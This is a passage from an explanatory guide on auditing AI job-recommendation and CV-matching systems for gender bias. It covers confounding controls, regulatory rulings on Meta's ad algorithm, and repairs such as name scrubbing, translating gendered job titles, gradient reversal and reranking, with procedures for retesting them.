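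Some controls can hide discrimination in an audit. Suppose a system recommends jobs paying €30,000 to former assistants and €50,000 to former managers. If 70 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men used to be assistants, the women's recommendations average €36,000 and the men's €42,000. Controlling for past occupation removes the whole €6,000 gap, because the system treats women and men with the same past occupation alike. But if some of the women were assistants because employers had refused to promote them, the system is passing on that discrimination. Controlling for desired wage can cause the same problem, since a woman's desired wage can reflect past underpayment. An audit should report the gap before and after each control, so that readers can see which one removes it.

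A remaining gap isn't proof of bias either, because people have preferences they don't enter in a form. To check for this, Bied and colleagues compared the recommendations with the jobs people applied for. With the same controls, women applied for jobs that paid 1.2% less than the jobs men applied for, and the jobs recommended to women paid 1.1% less than those recommended to men. Women's applications were 14 percentage points less likely than men's to be for heavily male occupations, and their recommendations were 7 points less likely. On these measures, the system didn't exaggerate the differences in behaviour between women and men.

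Distance is an exception. With the controls, women applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than men, but the system recommended them jobs 0.5 km further away than it recommended to men. Women's recommendations also matched their own search criteria slightly less well. The fit score is the average of five yes-or-no checks, so the gap of 0.011 means about one extra unmet criterion for every 18 women. The gap is small, but it is hard to justify as reflecting women's preferences, because the women had stated those criteria themselves. By another measure, the system worked better for women. Among people who found a job, it had ranked that job in the top 20 for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men.

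Researchers also disagree about what a recommender should aim for. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that it should maximise a person's expected gain, which depends on both how much she would like the job and how likely she is to get it. Predicting clicks, applications or hires doesn't generally produce the ranking that would do this, although a system based on applications came fairly close in their field experiments in France.

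Ranking jobs by their expected gain to the job seeker is sensible for an individual, but it can pass on employers' discrimination. Suppose job A is worth 100 points to a woman and she has a 20% chance of getting it, while job B is worth 80 points and she has a 15% chance. Ignoring the effort of applying, the expected gains are 20 and 12, so A ranks first. If discrimination halves her chance of getting A, its expected gain falls to 10 and B ranks first. This is realistic advice for her, but if the system does the same for every woman, fewer women will apply for job A.

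Regulators have started to hold platforms responsible for such patterns in job advertising. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that its owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, Dotto reported for CNN. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, research by the campaign group Global Witness was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. An outside audit can therefore carry legal weight even without access to the platform's records. In October 2025, the French rights watchdog also found indirect sex discrimination, a ruling that Meta rejects, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*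 (2025).

Following preferences that a person has stated is easier to justify than guessing them from gender. If 60% of women want flexible hours, a board that shows flexible jobs to every woman is wrong for the other 40%. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask people more about what they want. An auditor can test whether the answers make a difference by giving both profiles in a pair the same stated preferences, such as a management job with frequent travel. If the woman still sees more assistant posts than the man, her stated preferences don't justify the difference.

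## Reducing the bias and testing again

A developer who wants to reduce a gender gap can change the text before the model reads it, the way the model learns, or the finished ranking. Changing the text has the best evidence so far. But any repair can make the matching worse, or move the bias somewhere the original test doesn't cover, so the auditor has to test the system again.

### Removing names and gendered words

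The most direct way to reduce the bias is to delete names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms" before the system embeds a CV. In the simulation by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, the system found different shares of the best men and the best women, and deleting these words reduced the average gap between the two shares from 54 to 16 percentage points. The shortlists also became more accurate, as the share of the best candidates found, averaged over men and women, rose from 67% to 74%.

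Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, used a biased model to find out which words to remove:

1. Train a scoring model on biased scores.
2. Estimate how much each word contributed to each CV's score, using a technique called integrated gradients, and keep the 20 most influential words per CV.
3. Compare the most frequent of these words for women and men in each sector, and look for those that point to gender.
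4. Replace those words and the names with a placeholder, then train the model again.

The search found "husband" and "family", which a hand-written list of pronouns and titles would miss. After the repair, the selection-rate ratio for the shortlist rose from 0.44 to 0.97 with one language model and from 0.49 to 0.96 with another.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys got an average ratio of only 0.75 from the same collection of synthetic CVs. Part of the difference may be that they looked at the top 100 candidates, while Peña and colleagues looked at the top 500, and ratios usually look better on a longer shortlist. Peña and colleagues also seem to have chosen the words and measured the result on the same CVs, which would make the repair look more effective than it is.

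A person should check any list of words a program produces. In the education sector, the influential words included "psychology" and "health" for women and "engineering" and "economics" for men. These words reveal something about gender, but deleting them would also delete qualifications.

In Spanish or German, a program can't just delete the gendered words, because they include the job title. It can instead replace both forms with one, such as "docente" for "profesor" and "profesora", in both the candidates' profiles and the vacancies. Using the masculine form for everyone would also give women and men the same text, although an employer may dislike it for other reasons. The program must also change gendered adjectives and participles, since a single leftover "titulada" still shows that the candidate is a woman.

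The retest begins by checking the cleaned text. If the cleaned versions of a matched pair are identical, an embedding model has to rank them identically, so the matched-pair test checks only the cleaning program. The test should therefore use names that the developer didn't use to build the program, and the auditor should count the missed names by gender and origin. A program that recognises "Thomas" but not "Ayşe" would leave some women's gender visible while hiding most men's. The test can't detect bias from gendered wording that remains after cleaning.

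### Translating job titles into English

Translation can remove gendered endings without a word list. *A Two-Stage Multilingual Job Title Matching System* (Rodriguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2025) describes the Ixa group's TalentCLEF entry, which scored a perfect 1.000 for rank-biased overlap (RBO). A language model translated the Spanish and German titles, so "Vicepresidente de desarrollo de negocios" and the feminine "Vicepresidenta de desarrollo de negocios" both became "Business Development Vice President". The system then kept only titles that shared an occupation code with the query in ESCO, the European classification of jobs, and a second language model ranked them.

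The entry's mean average precision (MAP) for Spanish and German was only 0.171, compared with 0.336 for the organisers' baseline. It would be easy to conclude that translation destroyed useful information, but the team's other runs point the other way:

| Version | English MAP | Spanish MAP | German MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCO filter, no translation | 0.199 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| ESCO filter and translation | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.169 |
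| Translation, no ESCO filter | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

Translation raised MAP by 0.051 in Spanish and 0.059 in German. The system also did badly in English, where it had nothing to translate and the baseline scored 0.408. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that they relied too heavily on the ESCO filter, but the version without it did even worse. The short result lists may be a better explanation. The team prompted the language model to discard less closely related titles, and they cut long lists to 80 entries. Spanish queries have 58 relevant titles on average and German queries have 65. MAP gives no credit for a relevant title that is missing from the list.

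That cut could also create a new gender problem. When the system converts its English results back to Spanish, one English title can become both a masculine and a feminine title. If the list is too long, the cut might keep "Vicepresidente" and drop "Vicepresidenta". The RBO test wouldn't detect this, because it compares the results for masculine and feminine queries, and both could lose the same feminine title. In a candidate search, the dropped result could be a woman's CV.

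Translation can also keep gender cues or add new ones. "Camarera" may become "waitress", and a Spanish sentence without a pronoun may gain a "he" or "she" in English. The auditor should therefore count how many matched pairs produce identical English text before running any rankings, and then measure MAP with and without translation.

A job board could also keep the original language and search with both forms of a title. It would rank each vacancy by the average of its similarity scores for "abogado" and "abogada", so people who entered either form would see the same list. The board would need a reliable way to produce the other form, and a poor embedding of one form could make the results worse for everyone. No one seems to have published a test of this method for job matching.

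### An unexplained perfect score

Another TalentCLEF team, NLPnorth, also scored 1.000 for RBO, with a much better MAP of 0.469. In the 2025 overview, Gasco and colleagues describe its system as classification-based, meaning it predicts whether two titles match, but the team's own paper suggests that the submission used a different system. In *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025*, Zhang and van der Goot (2025) report that their classifier scored 0.421 in Spanish and 0.406 in German, an average of 0.41. The submission's scores match those of their embedding model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, in all three languages.

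That model embedded each query with a one-line instruction and ranked the titles by cosine similarity. The paper describes no step that would remove gendered endings. "Enfermero" and "enfermera", the masculine and feminine words for nurse, are therefore different inputs. It would be very surprising if more than a thousand similarity scores fell in exactly the same order for both, let alone for every pair in the test.

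Ixa's perfect score is also slightly odd, because its ranking model ran with a setting that adds randomness. Ranking the same English title twice would often produce two different lists. The team may have ranked each distinct title only once, which would explain the score, or a fault in the evaluation or the submitted files could have produced both perfect scores. Neither team's paper reports RBO, so this is only a guess. Anyone could repeat the test, since gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct is publicly available. Until someone does, NLPnorth's result is not good evidence that its method reduces gender bias.

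### Extracting skills and tasks

A system can also avoid most of the gendered text by ranking a summary of the CV. The team classum did this at TalentCLEF 2026 by extracting skills and tasks from CVs and vacancies. One of its runs had the highest average RBO of any entry, 0.990, and the best MAP for matching English vacancies to Spanish CVs, 0.704. Its best MAP for matching within one language, 0.714, came from a different run, so the 0.990 RBO doesn't apply to it.

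In the 2026 overview, Gasco and colleagues suggest that the extraction plausibly explains the stable rankings. But classum also combined several embedding models with language-model scoring and reranking, and averaging many scores could have made the rankings stable by itself. QTPride also used a language model to convert the CVs and vacancies into structured records, and its average RBO was only 0.884. One of its rankings still used the full text, which might explain the difference. Gasco and colleagues also list demographic masking among DevoMatcher's methods, but don't explain what the team masked or at which stage. DevoMatcher's RBO was 0.909.

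The developer could separate these explanations by running classum's system once on the extracted profiles and once on the full CVs, with the same models and the same way of combining scores. The difference between the two runs would isolate the effect of extraction.

Extraction can also introduce bias, because the language model might list different skills for the woman's version of a CV than for the man's. In 2025, the NT team had a language model describe each job before matching, and its rankings were the least stable that year. The auditor should compare the extracted profiles of each matched pair word by word and check whether the model leaves out real qualifications more often for one gender.

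### Gradient reversal

Instead of cleaning the text, a developer can train the scoring model to ignore gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did this with gradient reversal, which works as follows:

1. A network turns the CV's embedding and structured information, such as education and experience, into a new list of numbers.
2. One part of the network uses that list to predict the candidate's score, and another part uses it to guess the candidate's gender.
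3. Training adjusts the second part so that it guesses gender better.
4. The correction that the gender guess sends back to the earlier layers has its sign reversed, so those layers change in the direction that makes gender harder to guess.
5. The steps repeat. Ideally, the list ends up useful for predicting the score and useless for guessing gender.

In symbols, if $\theta$ stands for the settings of the earlier layers, ordinary training moves them against the gradient of the score error. Gradient reversal uses

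$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{score}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{gender}}}{\partial\theta}$$

where $L_{\text{score}}$ and $L_{\text{gender}}$ are the errors of the two predictions and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the network should hide gender. Suppose the two gradients for one setting are −2 and −3, so that raising the setting would improve both predictions. With $\lambda=0.5$, the result is −0.5, and training still raises the setting because it helps the score. With $\lambda=1$, the result is +1, so training lowers the setting and gives up some accuracy to hide gender.

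The table shows averages over the nine embedding models. The test set had equal numbers of women and men, and the percentages refer to the 100 candidates with the best unbiased scores.

| CV text | Training | Best men found | Best women found | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 93% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Original | Gradient reversal | 91% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 82% | 66% | 0.75 |
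| Scrubbed | Gradient reversal | 88% | 69% | 0.76 |

Gradient reversal helped women with every embedding model when the biographies still contained names and pronouns. Scrubbing the text worked better, even though the developers let models for the original biographies depart further from the biased scores to gain fairness (30%, compared with 10% for scrubbed text).

Combining the two methods found more of the best candidates of both genders, but the gap between men and women was about 19 points, slightly larger than with scrubbing alone. The gap shrank for five embedding models and grew for four. Each model had only one final test, with about 50 of the best candidates per gender, so these differences can depend on a few people. Seven of the nine models were still below the four-fifths threshold with the combined method.

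Peña and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related training method. Its selection-rate ratios were 0.85 and 0.83, lower than the 0.97 and 0.96 from removing words, but it found more of the best candidates (83% and 80%, compared with 75% and 73%). It also found more than models trained on the unbiased scores (78% and 75%), which is odd because training on the right answers should be an advantage. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than hiding gender, such as a training setting that happened to suit the task.

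This repair is of limited use in many matching systems. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys left the embedding models unchanged and trained a scoring network on top. A system that ranks directly by cosine similarity has no such network, so its developer would have to add one or retrain the embedding model. The method also needs CVs with known genders. Both experiments used English biographies, so they don't show whether the method works with Spanish or German grammar.

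Even if the gender predictor fails during training, a different classifier may still find the gender information. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys don't report gender leakage after gradient reversal. When Peña and colleagues plotted the CVs after their training, women and men still formed separate groups within each job sector. Auditors should therefore train a new classifier from scratch for the retest, preferably several of different types.

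### Training on both forms of a job title

For multilingual systems, a more natural change is to add paired job titles to the training data. The developer could present "abogado" and "abogada" as a matching pair, or duplicate every training example and use the other gender's title in the copy. Either should teach the model that both forms describe the same work. Eluz and colleagues found that balanced training sentences reduced bias toward masculine forms in machine translation, but no published study seems to have tested paired titles in job matching.

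Contrastive training could undermine the repair when one batch contains two pairs from the same occupation. Suppose a batch contains the pair "abogado" and "letrado" and also the pair "abogada" and "jurista", all words for lawyers or legal professionals. The usual loss treats "jurista" as a wrong answer for "abogado", so it pushes the two apart even though they belong together. The developer should put such pairs in separate batches or change the loss so that it doesn't count words from the same occupation as wrong answers for each other.

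The developer should leave whole occupations out of the added data and check whether the gap also shrinks for those, because a test on titles in that data would show little more than that the model had memorised them. The paired titles from García-Sardiña and colleagues would suit this test if the developer hasn't used them for training and a speaker of each language has corrected the German, French and Portuguese ones.

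### Reranking for group shares

The last stage at which bias can be reduced is after ranking, by reordering the finished list. In 2019, LinkedIn's engineers described a method for its recruiter search that makes the gender shares near the top of the list resemble those among the qualified candidates for that search. In a trial, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without harming the company's business measures, and LinkedIn then introduced the method for all recruiter search users.

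In its simplest form, the method fills the list from the top, one place at a time. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the qualified candidates, it must have at least $pk$ of the first $k$ places, rounded down. If a group is about to fall short, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the next place. Otherwise, the highest-scoring remaining candidate gets it.

In this invented example, 40% of the qualified candidates are women, but the original top ten includes only two women. The next three people on the original list are a man who scored 0.80 and two women who scored 0.79 and 0.78.

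| Place | Original ranking | Women required so far | After reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.90 | 0 | Man, 0.90 |
| 2 | Man, 0.89 | 0 | Man, 0.89 |
| 3 | Man, 0.88 | 1 | Woman, 0.87 |
| 4 | Woman, 0.87 | 1 | Man, 0.88 |
| 5 | Man, 0.86 | 2 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 6 | Man, 0.85 | 2 | Man, 0.86 |
| 7 | Man, 0.84 | 2 | Man, 0.85 |
| 8 | Man, 0.83 | 3 | Woman, 0.79 |
| 9 | Woman, 0.82 | 3 | Man, 0.84 |
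| 10 | Man, 0.81 | 4 | Woman, 0.78 |

The new top ten has four women, as intended. Two women move up from places 12 and 13, replacing the men who scored 0.83 and 0.81.

Reranking creates a legal problem because the employer now selects a woman with a score of 0.78 and rejects a man with 0.83, which looks very much like the different cut-offs by sex that Title VII prohibits. The reranked system also fails the matched-pair test, because a man with a score of 0.78 would not have made the list. It is less clear how the ban applies to a search tool that helps recruiters find people who haven't applied. EU law allows some positive action, but the EU's Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference for less qualified candidates.

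Reranking also doesn't correct the cause of the gap. If matched pairs had shown that the model takes 0.045 off every woman's score, removing that penalty would put three women in the top ten. If the model had no penalty, the original list with two women would already reflect how it scores the candidates' qualifications. Reranking puts four women in the top ten in both cases. It also requires data on everyone's gender, and guessing gender from first names will put some people in the wrong group.

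Repairing the text or the model is therefore safer for an employer's shortlist. The employer can also pass more people to the next stage without knowing anyone's gender. This gives candidates just below the old cut-off another chance, although the same bias can still affect who makes the new one. An auditor should retest a reranked system with the reranker both on and off, since equal shares of women and men in the final list can hide an unchanged bias in the scores.

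### Running the retest

The retest needs the original matched pairs to show what changed and a fresh set to show whether the repair works on CVs the developer hasn't seen. If the developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one that does best on the original pairs, some of that repair's advantage will probably be luck. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys avoided this by choosing their settings on one set of CVs and running the final test once on another.

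A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run the old and new systems on the original pairs with the same vacancies, metrics and control swaps. Calculate an interval for the difference between them, keeping each CV's results from both systems together.
2. Repeat the comparison with new names, CVs and occupations.
3. Report every language separately, including those that the developer didn't use to design the repair, and test cross-lingual matching if the product offers it.
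4. Calculate MAP for the masculine and feminine versions, and give both scores as well as the gap.
5. Train a new classifier to measure gender leakage.
6. Test the embedding stage, any reranker and the complete system.

The individual MAP scores matter because a repair can close the gap by making the results worse for everyone. In this invented example, an auditor compares two repairs using 400 matched CVs.

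| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the man's version reaches the top ten | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Only the woman's version reaches the top ten | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| MAP, masculine versions | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| MAP, feminine versions | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Gender leakage (0.5 is guessing) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Repair A is the better choice. It improves the results for women and removes nearly all the difference in shortlist places, although it leaves a gap of 0.01 in MAP and hardly reduces leakage. Repair B leaves no gap and reduces leakage much more, but it makes the results for women worse.

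The auditor should repeat the full test whenever the developer changes the embedding model, the reranker, a prompt, the translation step or the program that removes names. A change in the occupations or languages the employer recruits for is also a good reason to repeat it. Each report should record the version of every component, because the results apply only to that combination.

Some changes are not announced, especially when an employer rents the model from another company. A simple safeguard is to keep a few dozen matched pairs, embed them every week and compare the results with the stored embeddings. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same text should give the same embedding, so a larger change means that somebody has altered the model or how the text is prepared. For a language model whose answers vary, the auditor can compare average scores over several runs.

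After a repair, the developer also has to reprocess the stored CVs. Otherwise the system may remove names from new applications but still use embeddings for older candidates that were computed with their names included, and a retest that uses only newly uploaded CVs would not reveal the difference.
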